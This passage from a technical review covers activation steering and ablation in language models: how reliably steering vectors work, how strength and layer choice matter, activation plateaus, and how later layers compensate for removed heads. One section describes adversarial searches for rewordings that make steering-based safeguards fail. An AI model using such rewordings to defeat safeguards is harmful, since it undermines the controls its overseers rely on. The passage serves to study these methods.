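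Adding the same instruction to every training prompt made the differences agree much more closely, and for most datasets ten pairs then produced nearly the same vector as the full set. But the resulting vectors didn't steer more reliably. Agreement between pairs seems to predict success when it reflects how the model represents the behaviour, but it can also come from shared wording in the prompts. Braun notes that the evidence is correlational, and suggests that agreement, separation and good steering may all result from the model representing a behaviour along a single direction.

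### Rewording the question

A vector that works on a question should still work if the user phrases it differently. *Adversarial Robustness of Activation Steering in Large Language Models* (Le and Le, 2026) tested this on five models, from 1.5 billion to 30 billion parameters, with four steering methods. Programs altered the questions by replacing words with synonyms, changing characters, as in a misspelling, or filling in masked words. Each program searched for a version of the question that kept roughly the same meaning but made the steered model less likely to give the wanted answer, and stopped when the probability of that answer fell below 30%.

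Across the four personas and three models with the most detailed results, the searches found a successful rewording for 45% to 95% of the questions. A successful rewording doesn't always mean that the steering failed. In one test of conscientiousness, the 30-billion-parameter model gave the wanted answer a probability of 94% without steering and 93% or 94% with it. Rewording the question lowered this to about 14%. The vector had contributed almost nothing, so the rewording had mainly changed the model's own answer.

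Directional robustness, the share of inputs on which adding the vector still raises LD after the rewording, separates these effects better. In the worst case, a self-improvement persona in Qwen3-14B, it fell from 74% to 10%. In several other cases it stayed at 50% because the vector had been no better than chance on the original questions. Rewording also weakened steering on most of the inputs tested, even where the direction of the effect didn't change.

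These results show that a program can find harmful rewordings. They don't show how often an ordinary typing error would disable a vector, since Le and Le didn't test random errors or rewordings by people who weren't trying to make steering fail. The worst-case result matters most for safeguards, which users may try to defeat.

The choice of layer was also sensitive to wording. Le and Le used LayerNavigator, which scores each layer by how well the two classes separate and how closely the training pairs agree, much like the predictors in Braun's work. When they reworded the training questions and recalculated the scores, the highest-scoring layer moved by up to 17 positions according to the paper's summary, though its detailed results include average shifts of 20. Many shifts were much smaller, but in most cases the new choice was further from the layer where steering worked best. Good geometric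 scores on one set of prompts may therefore not identify the right layer for another.

### Other models and larger models

Much of this evidence comes from Llama-2-7B-Chat, but the pattern of success and failure partly carries over to other models. Tan's team ranked their datasets by steerability in Llama and Qwen, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.77. Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-70B gave similar rankings. A behaviour that steers badly in one model is therefore likely to steer badly in another. The spread between inputs was less consistent, with a correlation of 0.47 between Llama and Qwen, so a test on one model is a weaker guide to how many inputs will go wrong in another.

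Methods that work well in a few models can also fail in others. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested up to 36 models from 14 families. They tested function vectors, which Todd's team had built from the outputs of selected attention heads, and task vectors, which replace the residual stream at one layer with the stream from a prompt that contains examples of a task. They didn't test the contrastive vectors that Tan and Braun used.

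Both methods should let a model do a task, such as giving the opposite of a word, without seeing any examples. Da Silva and colleagues compared the results with the model's accuracy when it did see five examples. They tried every layer and kept the best result for each combination of model and task:

| Method | Reached 50% of five-example accuracy | Reached 90% | Reached 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, default settings | 47% of combinations | 20% | 12% |
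| Function vectors, best settings found | 76% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vectors | 69% | 35% | 16% |

Searching for better settings helped a great deal, so some apparent failures came from reusing settings that suited the original models. For instance, Todd's team found that about 10 heads were enough for GPT-J, but Mistral-7B needed 128 before a function vector for capital cities had any effect. Even with the best settings, about a quarter of the combinations recovered less than half of the five-example accuracy. The researchers found no clear pattern in the models' size, design or training that explained this.

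Larger models may be harder to steer, though the evidence is thin. Ali, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, steered the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 towards or away from refusing harmful requests. They described the largest effect at each size with the formula

y = 0.081 + 2.4·e^(−0.42x)

If x is the number of parameters in billions, the formula gives about 0.21, 0.09 and 0.08 for the three models. Nearly all the decline is between the two smaller ones. The formula also has three adjustable numbers and is fitted to only three models, so a good fit is weak evidence for a general law.

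Ali and colleagues suggest that the extra computation in larger models may outweigh the vector's effect. They didn't test this idea, which resembles the explanation that the surrounding sky outweighs an inserted door. Alternatively, the larger models may already have refused most of the requests, leaving little room for their probability of refusing to rise. This explanation fits the paper's finding that steering away from refusal worked better than steering towards it, and measuring LD would help to check it. Other methods don't show the same decline. For example, Da Silva's team found that task vectors worked reasonably well in all seven models they tested with at least 13 billion parameters.

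### What better vectors have repaired

These results suggest that the vector itself is often the problem. It may represent the wrong mixture of features, or average differences that have little in common. *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) adds evidence for this by testing vectors from several datasets on one another's inputs. On four of five datasets, the vector that moved the most inputs in the right direction came from a different dataset. For questions about self-awareness, for example, the best vector was one for accepting correction, even though the vectors for the two behaviours pointed in partly opposite directions. Some of these results could be luck, because there were several vectors to choose from, but a vector that captured its own behaviour well should have been hard to beat.

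If the vector is at fault, building it from different activity should help. Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Where Steering Signals Come From* by steering three models to mention a concept, adopt a style, refuse requests or give nonsensical answers. They varied the text that supplied the activity, and whether they took the activity from the last token or averaged it over all tokens. They counted a result as a success only if the output showed the behaviour and remained readable.

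| Text used to build the vector | Success with last token | Success with average over tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt asking for the behaviour | 48% | 33% |
| Prompt and answer | 25% | 43% |
| Answer only | 22% | 20% |

Steering vectors worked best when built from the model's activity just before it began to answer, and worst when built from text that already showed the behaviour. Ye and colleagues conclude that steering works best with activity that prepares the model to do something, rather than activity that records what it has already done. When they removed the direction associated with preparation from the vectors built from prompts and answers, success fell by 8 to 22 percentage points.

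They then improved the vectors by removing activity unrelated to the behaviour. To make a vector for dogs, they took the activity for an instruction and examples about dogs followed by an unfinished answer, such as "During the week, I feel less stressed with my". They subtracted the activity for the same unfinished answer without the instruction and examples. The resulting vector contains less of the question and the sentence and more of the push towards dogs. Compared with ordinary contrasting prompts, this method raised the success rate of vectors built by simple averaging from 60% to 86% in Gemma, from 35% to 55% in Llama and from 58% to 73% in Qwen.

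These large gains seem to conflict with Braun's finding that the kind of training prompt made little difference. Some of Braun's prompts also captured activity just before the answer. Differences in method could explain the conflict. Braun used one layer and one strength and measured a choice between two answers, while Ye and colleagues measured written responses and kept the best result from many layers and strengths. They acknowledge that keeping the best result can overstate how well a single setting would work in practice. They also reported success rates without checking whether the vector made the behaviour less likely on some inputs, so a minority of inputs could still be anti-steerable with their improved vectors.

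Training on harder examples has also only partly helped. When Le and Le built vectors from reworded questions, two of the four methods became more reliable on other reworded questions, mainly in the medium and large models. LayerNavigator often failed to find the layer where the new vectors worked best. *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering* found that settings strong enough to move almost every input often made the text incoherent or off-topic, so increasing the strength isn't a simple solution either.

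The remaining failures may mean that no single vector suits every input. Braun's thesis favours this explanation and proposes more flexible edits that depend on the model's existing activity. Le and Le tested one such method, ODESteer, which adapts its edit to each input. It was no more robust to rewording than the fixed vectors, and building it from reworded questions barely improved it.

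## Setting the strength of an edit

Someone has to choose how strong an edit should be, whether it is fixed or adapts to each input. A weak edit can have no visible effect because the later layers barely respond to small changes in the activity they receive, or because the prompt makes the behaviour so unlikely that even a large increase in its odds leaves it rare. An edit strong enough to overcome both obstacles may ruin the text.

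### Flat regions around normal activity

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, moved a model's activity gradually from one prompt to another. One pair of prompts began "The house at the end of the street was" and ended with either "very" or "in". Let A and B be the residual streams at the last token of the two prompts, after the first layer. The researchers ran the first prompt but put

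A + t(B − A)

in place of A, for 50 values of t from 0 to 1. They then measured how far the activity after the last layer had moved from its starting point. Linear layers would have given a straight line. Instead, the curve was nearly flat at first, jumped, and flattened out again. The logits for the two prompts' most likely next words, "quiet" and "a", followed a similar curve, so the jump was also a change in what the model predicted.

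The flat area around a normal activity is called an activation plateau, or a stable region in Janiak's terms. An edit that stays on the plateau fails silently, in the "no effect" way. Prompt pairs with similar meanings, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", gave roughly straight lines, which the researchers take to suggest that both prompts lie in the same region.

Training seems to produce these regions. Janiak's team used 1,000 pairs of unrelated passages from books and found nearly straight lines in untrained models and steeper jumps as training went on. Larger models also had steeper jumps, up to the largest tested, which had 7 billion parameters. The team saw similar results in several other model families but not in Gemma.

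*Activation plateaus: Where and how they emerge* (Shinkle and Heimersheim, 2025) traced the plateaus in GPT-2 Large to the MLPs. Freezing the MLPs' outputs at their average over all the steps from A to B removed the plateaus, while freezing the attention outputs made little difference. Each layer after the edit flattened the plateaus further and sharpened the boundary between them. Plateaus should therefore interfere less with an edit near the end of the network, though such an edit has fewer layers in which to take effect.

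Early in the network, a push may have to be large to have much effect. *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* (Heimersheim and Mendel, 2024) found that GPT-2 Small's predictions barely changed until the activity was turned by about 40° in a random direction. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) pushed the same model's activity in a straight line. The response rose most steeply after a push of about 21 units towards another prompt's activity, or 26 towards a random point with similar statistics. The activity was typically about 56 units long, so even the shorter of these pushes was over a third of its length.

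The gap between 21 and 26 suggests that the network responds more readily to meaningful directions than to random ones. Heimersheim has since become less confident in the original report's evidence for this, because later work showed that much of the difference could come from the choice of random baseline.

### Measuring the edge of a plateau

A better test compares meaningful directions with mixtures of themselves. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, did this by rotating the activity a towards a chosen direction:

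a(θ) = cos θ · a + sin θ · |a| · u

Here u is a unit vector perpendicular to a, and θ is the angle of rotation. At 30°, the component along a shrinks to 87% of its original length, and the activity gains a component along u half as long as a. The activity's total length stays the same, so any effect must come from the change in direction.

They made the edit at an early layer, at the last token of each of 30 short snippets of web text, and measured how far the activity moved at the second-to-last layer. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest θ at which the median movement passes a threshold. For each pair of directions, they set the threshold at half the peak response of the less responsive direction.

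The researchers then pushed towards two directions at once, in varying proportions. Let x and y be the amounts of push along the two directions when the plateau breaks, and x₁ and y₁ the amounts needed along each direction alone. They fitted the results with a curve called a superellipse:

(x/x₁)^p + (y/y₁)^p = 1

If p is 2 and the two directions are equally sensitive, the curve is a circle, and a mixture breaks the plateau after the same total push as either direction alone. If p is above 2, the curve bulges outwards and mixtures need more push. For an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions, the required push is √2 · 2^(−1/p) times as large. At p = 2.4 this is about 1.06, so the mixture needs about 6% more push. It would need at most 41% more, when each direction has a completely separate threshold.

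A pair of directions for wealth and gender in Gemma-2-9B gave p = 2.40. The results for all the directions tested in that model separate fairly clearly:

| Kind of direction | Mean p | Median p |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive, built like a steering vector | 2.42 | 2.30 |
| SAE latents | 2.28 | 2.19 |
| MELBO, from a search for pushes with large effects on later layers | 2.21 | 2.16 |
| Main directions in which the activity varies (PCA) | 2.03 | 1.97 |
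| Average difference between random pairs of prompts | 2.05 | 2.02 |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.02 |

The random pairs are the most useful control because their directions come from real activity and lack only a shared concept. Contrastive directions also had p above 2 in five other models, and when the researchers edited different layers or added a vector instead of rotating. As they turned the contrastive directions towards random ones, p fell steadily from 2.4 to 2.0.

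An extra 6% is too little to explain many failed edits. The extra could be larger for a vector that mixes many features, as a steering vector may if its training pairs have little in common. If the same formula held for an even mixture of 100 equally sensitive directions, p = 2.4 would mean that the edit needs 47% more push, but Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested only pairs of directions.

A curve can also cross their threshold without starting flat, since any curve that rises far enough passes half its peak. So the angles alone don't show whether Gemma has the plateaus that Janiak's team didn't see.

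### Why small changes might have little effect

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim were testing a theory, held by many researchers, that a language model represents more features than its residual stream has dimensions. This arrangement is known as superposition. The features' directions can't all be at right angles, so one active feature also produces a little false activity along others. To stop this interference from building up, later layers would have to suppress small changes spread over many features and still respond to a clear signal along one. They call this feature-specific error correction, and it predicts both plateaus and a p above 2.

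If p were exactly 2, the response would depend on a weighted sum of squares. That sum can favour at most one independent direction per dimension of the stream, which is too few if there are more features than dimensions.

The researchers also tried their method on a small artificial network that removes noise from its input, where they knew the true features. In one version, the plateau broke after a push of 4.1 to 4.3 along a true feature, 4.7 along an even mixture of two, and 5.9 in a random direction. The exponent was 3 to 3.4 for true features but only 2.3 to 2.6 for directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to them. The value of 2.3 in language models could therefore come from steering vectors that only roughly match the real features, but weaker error correction with perfectly matched vectors could also produce it.

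Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim offer other explanations for plateaus. Training may have made models robust to small changes in general, without any error correction. A commenter on Heimersheim and Mendel's report similarly argued that a model that predicts well should be insensitive to most small variations, with or without superposition. Alternatively, normal activity may fill only a small part of the available space, and later layers may bring slightly abnormal activity back towards it. General robustness would explain the plateaus but not why p differs between kinds of direction. A high p also doesn't prove that a direction is a feature, since the researchers' preliminary searches for the highest values found directions that didn't otherwise behave like features.

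Some evidence suggests that later layers do bring activity back. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) followed an added vector through a model and found that the residual stream gradually turned back towards its unedited direction. Dilution could explain part of this, since a fixed vector makes up a smaller share of the stream as other layers add to it. But the change along the added vector also shrank in absolute terms, roughly exponentially, so later layers were partly cancelling it.

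### How the prompt sets the strength required

A push that gets through the network may still leave the answer unchanged because of the prompt. The proposal by Bigelow and colleagues that steering and examples each add to the log-odds of a behaviour makes it possible to calculate how much push a given prompt requires. In their account, steering changes the model's prior, which is how likely it considers the behaviour before it sees any examples:

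log-odds of the behaviour = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

Here m is the steering multiplier and a is its effect per unit. The constant b is the log-odds with no steering and no examples, and N is the number of examples of the behaviour in the prompt. The constants γ and α describe how quickly evidence builds up. If α is between 0 and 1, each new example adds less than the one before.

The behaviour becomes more likely than not when the log-odds pass zero, which happens at

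N* = [−(a·m + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α))

Take an invented case in which a = 2, b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, so that the log-odds are 2m − 6 + √N. Without steering, the behaviour takes over at 36 examples, because √36 = 6. A researcher who steers against it with m = −1 delays this to 64 examples. The probabilities are:

| Examples in prompt | m = +1 | m = 0 | m = −1 | m = −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8% | 0.25% | 0.03% | below 0.001% |
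| 36 | 88% | 50% | 12% | 0.25% |
| 64 | 98% | 88% | 50% | 1.8% |
| 100 | 99.8% | 98% | 88% | 12% |

Steering with m = −1 subtracts 2 from the log-odds in every row, but it looks useful only in the middle rows. With no examples, the behaviour is already rare without steering. With 100 examples, steering lowers its probability only from 0.98 to 0.88. The number of examples needed to overcome the steering grows from 64 at m = −1 to 100 at m = −2 and 144 at m = −3.

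Bigelow's team tested the formula on Llama-3.1-8B with five personas, such as a psychopath and someone who believes that life has no meaning. They used yes-or-no questions like those in Tan's datasets, preceded in the prompt by up to 128 others with answers that matched the persona. For each combination of prompt length and steering strength, they averaged the probability of a matching answer over 100 random prompts. They then fitted a, b, γ and α for each persona.

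Many of the probabilities at strengths left out of the fit were close to 1, which makes the correlation of 0.98 there less impressive. The correlation for the crossover point N*, which is harder to predict, was 0.97. It was also 0.97 in Gemma-2-9B and 0.91 in Qwen-2.5-7B. For personas the model adopts more readily, such as one with an interest in science, the correlation between predicted and real probabilities fell to 0.87.

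### Where the formula stops working

The formula holds only for a limited range of strengths. In Llama, the log-odds changed steadily between m = −3 and m = 3 for three of the personas, but only between −1.5 and 1.5 for the other two. At much larger strengths, the probability of a fitting answer drifted towards 50%, however many examples the prompt contained. This matters most when suppressing a behaviour. If the behaviour's unsteered probability is 0.25%, steering far too strongly against it could raise that probability to 50%, because the answers no longer depend on the question.

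In the invented example, reducing the probability at 100 examples to its original 0.25% would take m = −5. If the formula stopped working at −3, as it did for some of the real personas, no usable strength would reduce the probability that far.

Steering had no clear effect in some models, such as phi-4-mini. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that these models may represent the behaviour in a way that a single direction can't capture, or may not represent it at all. Even in models that responded, steering typically worked at only one or a few layers. The best layer was 12 for Llama and 20 for Gemma.

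A more basic limitation is that the formula is fitted to averages. If each prompt had its own plateau, with its answer flipping suddenly at a different strength, the average over 100 prompts would still rise smoothly, much as the formula predicts. A good fit therefore doesn't show that steering adds the same amount on every prompt, and the anti-steerable inputs in other experiments suggest that it often doesn't. The formula is more useful for estimating how strongly to steer a kind of prompt than for guaranteeing the result on any single prompt.

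### What too strong a push does to the text

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) explains why strong steering damages text, using a simplified model that has learned its training data perfectly. In that model, steering multiplies the probability of each token z by e^(m·M(z)), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. M(z) measures, on a log scale, how much more often z follows text about the target concept than other text.

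Suppose that a vector for joy acts on three possible next words. "The" has M = 0, "happy" has M = 2 and "ecstatic" has M = 3:

| Strength m | "the" | "happy" | "ecstatic" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 1 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 2 | 9% | 50% | 41% |
| 4 | below 0.1% | 14% | 86% |

As the edit gets stronger, "happy" becomes more likely and then less likely. A word's probability rises only while its M is above the average M, weighted by the words' current probabilities, and strengthening the edit raises that average. When the edit is strong enough, the word with the highest M gets nearly all the probability, and the model repeats it whether or not it fits the sentence.

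The three researchers found the same rise and fall in eleven real language models. At very high strengths, a few tokens dominated, such as "happiness" and "laughter" when the concept was joy. The strength at which a word's probability peaked depended on the prompt, so a setting that suits one prompt may be too weak or too strong for another. The concept usually became more common as the strength increased, but in some cases a punctuation mark became the most likely token and the output degenerated.

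In real models, if the added vector is much longer than the original activity, normalisation leaves little except the vector's direction. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that the logits then approach values that depend only on the vector, not the prompt. This could explain why Bigelow's team saw answers drift towards chance. "Yes" was the fitting answer to half of their questions, so a model that always gave the same answer would also score 50%.

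Damage begins well before that point. Cross-entropy measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, and in the simplified model it rises with the square of m when m is small, so doubling a weak push roughly quadruples the increase. In the real models, cross-entropy also rose in both directions from m = 0 and levelled off only at large strengths.

The cost depends on the vector as well as on the strength setting. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) reports perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens that a model is choosing between. One vector for suppressing fabrication came from the last token of the prompt, and another came from the tokens of the response:

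| Strength | Perplexity, vector from prompt | Perplexity, vector from response |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 5.23 | 7.99 |
| −1 | 7.28 | 48.17 |
| −1.5 | 13.85 | 276 |

The vector from the response did more damage and steered less effectively. Random vectors left perplexity close to normal, which fits the finding that plateaus extend further in random directions, so a random vector is a poor guide to how strong an edit a model can tolerate.

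Combining vectors can make the damage much worse. In *GEMS*, Deng (2026) added three vectors, for empathy, accountability and minimalism, at twelve consecutive layers of Qwen3.5-4B. The residual stream grew to as much as 3.4 times its usual length, and the probability of the most likely next token fell from 43% to 11%. Even at a lower strength, perplexity rose from 15 to 80,186. The vectors pointed in similar directions, so their effects mostly added up.

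Deng's own method makes the vectors perpendicular and keeps the length of each attention output fixed. With three vectors, it scored 98% on a set of school maths problems, compared with 4% for plain addition and 92% for the unedited model. Controlling the length clearly helps, but at the standard settings the method turns each attention output by at most about 9°, so its score doesn't show that a strong edit can be harmless.

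### When a stronger push won't help

Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest choosing the strength in two steps. The first is to find the largest m before the output clearly degenerates, for example because most of the probability falls on a few tokens. The second is to find the strength below that limit that produces the most of the target concept without raising cross-entropy past a chosen amount.

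However, cross-entropy may be the wrong safeguard. *Steering at the Source* (2026) found that steered models' text became incoherent in ways that their fluency and knowledge scores didn't predict. Exaggerating a trait caused this at lower strengths than suppressing one. Someone choosing a strength therefore has to judge the steered text itself. Newer and larger models have the same problem. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that strengthening a uniform push towards honesty or compassion made Qwen3.6-27B's text less coherent.

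There may also be little room between a push that does nothing and one that does damage. According to *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026), a steering vector often has to be about as long as the activity itself, or longer. Running each prompt at several strengths, and recording the logits as well as the answers, can show whether a stronger push is worth trying:

| As the strength increases | Likely reason | Is more strength worth trying? |
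|---|---|---|
| The logits hardly move and then jump | A plateau | Yes, in small steps near the jump |
| The log-odds rise steadily but the answer stays the same | Strong evidence in the prompt | Yes, while the rise stays steady and the text stays coherent |
| The log-odds fall | A vector that works backwards on this input | No, it would make the result worse |
| The answers to different questions become alike | A push that has swamped the prompt | No, the push is already too strong |
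| Nothing changes until the text breaks down | The wrong layer or the wrong vector | No, change the layer or the vector first |

An experiment on story reading illustrates the last row. Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026), in *Stories in Space*, asked Llama-3.1-8B to rate how happy, sad or angry short stories were. They first steered the model by adding the vector that best predicted a rating from its activity. At a single layer, the edit changed the activity as intended, but the change faded within a few layers and the ratings stayed the same. Adding the vector at seven layers made the change last until the output. This also made the edit stronger overall, which may account for some of the improvement. But a vector made from a difference of averages worked at a single layer, so the choice of vector mattered too.

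The edits that worked also changed unintended ratings. Steering towards sadness made the model rate stories as angrier and less happy, and ratings for emotions that the model treated as similar tended to change together. Vectors made from a difference of averages had less effect on unintended ratings, but they also had a smaller maximum effect on the intended emotion.

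## Checking whether later layers compensate

The edit that faded in the story-reading experiment may have failed because later layers counteracted it. Researchers have studied such compensation mainly by removing components, not by adding vectors. If ablating an attention head barely changes the output, the head may have done nothing useful on that prompt, or later components may have compensated for its removal.

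### Measuring self-repair

The residual stream is a sum, so each component's output adds a definite amount to the correct token's logit if the final normalisation is held fixed. This amount, called the component's direct effect, excludes its influence through later components.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, compare the change in the logit with the change in the head's direct effect:

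self-repair = Δlogit − Δdirect effect

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit. If nothing else changed, ablating the head would lower the logit by 0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so the rest of the network has offset 60% of the expected drop.

The logit can also fall by more than the direct effect. If it fell by 0.8, the formula would give −0.3. This happens when later components work less well without the head, which Rushing and Nanda call downstream breakage. The formula gives only the net result, so 0.4 of repair and 0.4 of breakage would look like no response.

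### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

In 2022, Wang and colleagues found an early case of compensation in GPT-2 Small. They gave the model sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is the name that appears only once. Three attention heads, known as name movers, copy that name to the output. When the researchers ablated these heads, other heads took over much of the copying.

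In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026), removing the three name movers lowered the right name's lead over the wrong one only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits, while the combined direct effect of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

McDougall and colleagues explained part of this behaviour in 2023. One head in GPT-2 Small lowers the logit of whatever token the model is about to predict, an effect they called copy suppression. Without the name movers, the prediction is weaker, so the head suppresses it less.

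In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found compensation in a much larger model, Chinchilla 7B. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". For each prompt, they resample-ablated one whole layer at a time and measured the change in every later layer's direct effect on the most likely token. In their examples, ablating an important attention layer made attention layer 20 contribute more, while most other attention layers hardly changed. They called this the Hydra effect. Later MLPs, which had been lowering the same token's logit, also lowered it less.

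At the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The later response was also fairly predictable there from the lost direct effect. At layer 23 of 32, a linear fit explained 92% of the variation.

### Removing single heads on ordinary text

Factual prompts are a narrow test, and removing a whole layer is a drastic edit. Rushing and Nanda therefore ablated one head at a time in Pythia-1B, on a million tokens from its training data. They also used resample ablation, and later repeated the test in other models. Because a head tends to matter on only a few tokens, they averaged self-repair over the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest.

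Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was usually partial and varied greatly from token to token. For some heads, the size of the direct effect barely predicted how much the logit would change. Sometimes the repair was larger than the original loss, so the model did better without the head.

Rushing and Nanda found self-repair even for heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B. No attention or MLP layer comes after these heads, so something else must have caused the self-repair.

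### How normalisation raises the remaining logits

Let R be the final residual stream, S the size-dependent factor by which normalisation divides it, and L the direction the model uses to read off the correct token's logit. Then

logit = (R · L)/S

Suppose that ablating a head changes its output by ΔH and nothing else responds except the normalisation factor, which becomes S′. The new logit is

logit′ = ((R + ΔH) · L)/S′ = (S/S′)·logit + (S/S′)·Δdirect effect

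because Δdirect effect = (ΔH · L)/S. Subtracting the original logit gives

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1)·logit + (S/S′)·Δdirect effect

If the stream gets shorter, S/S′ is above 1 and the existing logit grows. With a logit of 15, a lost direct effect of 0.3 and S/S′ = 1.02, the rescaling adds 0.02 × 15 = 0.3 and the lost contribution subtracts 1.02 × 0.3 = 0.306. The logit falls by only 0.006, even though no later component has compensated for the head.

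Rescaling also changes the other tokens' logits. If the head didn't affect a rival token's logit of 10, rescaling raises that logit to 10.2. The correct token's lead then falls from 5 to about 4.79, so roughly two thirds of the 0.3 loss remains. A researcher can therefore find different amounts of repair depending on whether they measure the correct token's logit or its lead.

Ablating a useful head tends to shorten the residual stream because the head's output often points in the same direction as other components' outputs. Rushing and Nanda examined one head in Pythia-160M on the tokens where it mattered most. Zero ablation shortened the stream on every token, mean ablation on 98.75% and resample ablation on 90.66%.

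They estimate that normalisation may account for about 30% of self-repair, but this number is fragile. Their calculation divides the repair due to normalisation by the head's direct effect, not by the total repair. They also limited each token's result to between 0% and 100%, because the raw percentages were too extreme to average usefully. They treat the figure as a sign that normalisation matters, not as a precise measurement.

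Other studies attribute less to normalisation. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, removed the ten most important name-retrieving heads from GPT-2 XL and measured 0.97 logits of repair. Normalisation supplied about 0.14 of that. They measured the lead of one name over another, which may partly explain the lower share. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, attribute at most 4.5% of the response they checked to normalisation. Their main edit reversed a signal instead of removing it, and reversing a signal does not necessarily shorten the stream.

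### Components that stop subtracting

Later components can also restore a logit by subtracting less from it. Suppose an early head adds 1 to the correct token's logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, for a net contribution of 0.3. Ablating the head removes the 1, but the neuron then stops subtracting its 0.7. The logit falls by only 0.3, and the formula gives 0.7 of self-repair.

Rushing and Nanda found such erasure neurons in the last MLP layer of several models. In Llama-7B, that layer has 11,008 neurons, but when they ablated one head, the single neuron that compensated most made up for a tenth of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. The neurons differed from prompt to prompt. In a similar test on Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of tokens. Many other neurons made small changes that largely cancelled one another, so the few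 strongest neurons are only part of the explanation.

Gupta and colleagues separated the sources of repair on the name task. If D is the direct effect lost from the removed heads, the loss at the output is

loss = D − R − B − N

R is the reduction in copy suppression, B is the net change in all other heads and MLPs, and N is the effect of normalisation. In GPT-2 XL, removing ten heads gave R = 0.32 and B = 0.51. The suppressing heads had been subtracting 0.41 logits before the edit, so ending their suppression entirely would have restored only another 0.09 logits.

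This also helps explain a difference between small and large models. When the researchers removed 0.5 logits of direct effect from Pythia models, the 410-million-parameter model recovered all of it and ended slightly above its original score, while the 12-billion-parameter model still lost 0.38 logits. Before the removal, the suppressing heads had subtracted about 1.1 logits in the small model but only 0.2 in the large one. An ablation tested on a small model could therefore look much safer than it would be on a larger model in the same family.

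The trend may not hold for other tasks or model families. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) examines induction heads, which help a model continue a repeated passage by finding what came next the first time. Removing the five main induction heads destroyed 3.6% to 63.7% of this ability, depending on the model, and two of the larger GPT-2 models lost the least. Some of this could be redundancy. If many other heads were already doing the same job, they would preserve most of the ability without changing.

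### Finding a backup that looks idle

A backup head may contribute almost nothing until another head fails, so in the unedited model it can look exactly like an irrelevant head. Gong and colleagues prove that no score based only on each head's activity, gradient and individual ablation effect in the unedited model can always tell the two apart.

They ablate each candidate head in the unedited model and again after removing the main heads, then rank the candidates by how much their effect grows. On the name task, a randomly chosen backup head ranked above a randomly chosen non-backup head 94% of the time, versus 67% for the best of the compared methods that used only the unedited model. When the researchers instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, their method's score fell from 94% to 40%, so the backups were responding to the loss of particular heads rather than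 to damage in general.

*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) provides similar evidence from image classifiers. It compares removing a block of layers with applying a disturbance of the same size that is unrelated to the block's work. Compensation depended on what the block had computed rather than on the size of the disturbance.

Gong's method works less well outside the task where the backups were already known. Its ranking agreed with a direct measurement of repair in eleven of twelve tests across four mechanisms, but the average rank agreement was only 0.12. The method can suggest which heads to test, but a high rank doesn't show that a head is a backup.

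### Whether the response was already there

Ahmad and colleagues argue that the opposition exists before the edit and that ablation reveals it, although the word "self-repair" suggests a component that switches on in response to damage. They asked four models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried about half of the answer. They then set those neurons to a range of values between their normal activity and their activity on a matching statement with the opposite answer.

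On their scale, λ = 1 is the normal value, λ = 0 is halfway between the two statements, and λ = −1 is the value from the opposite statement. For most later units they tested, the contribution to the answer followed a straight line:

contribution = own + γλ

The slope γ is negative if the unit opposes the signal. Of 81 later units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those opposed the signal. Lines fitted to three values of λ predicted the response at values in between, which is evidence against a sudden switch.

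A unit that looks idle can still follow such a line. For example, if own = 0.5 and γ = −0.5, the unit contributes 0 at λ = 1, 0.5 at λ = 0 and 1 at λ = −1. In GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten name-task heads that the edit could reach fitted the law, and all seven opposed the signal.

This account also shows how ordinary ablation can strengthen or even reverse a signal instead of removing it. Suppose a neuron's activity is 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner, so the neutral value is 2. Setting the neuron to zero gives λ = −2 on the true statement, which reverses the signal and doubles its strength. On the false statement it gives λ = 2, which doubles the signal without reversing it.

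Such differences may explain some of the variation that Rushing and Nanda saw between tokens. They concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation, while Ahmad and colleagues argue that it has one. The newer evidence supports a simple rule for many units but doesn't establish it for all self-repair. It comes mainly from one true-or-false task, and the researchers chose units whose outputs were related to words such as "true" and "wrong".

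### Why training might produce self-repair

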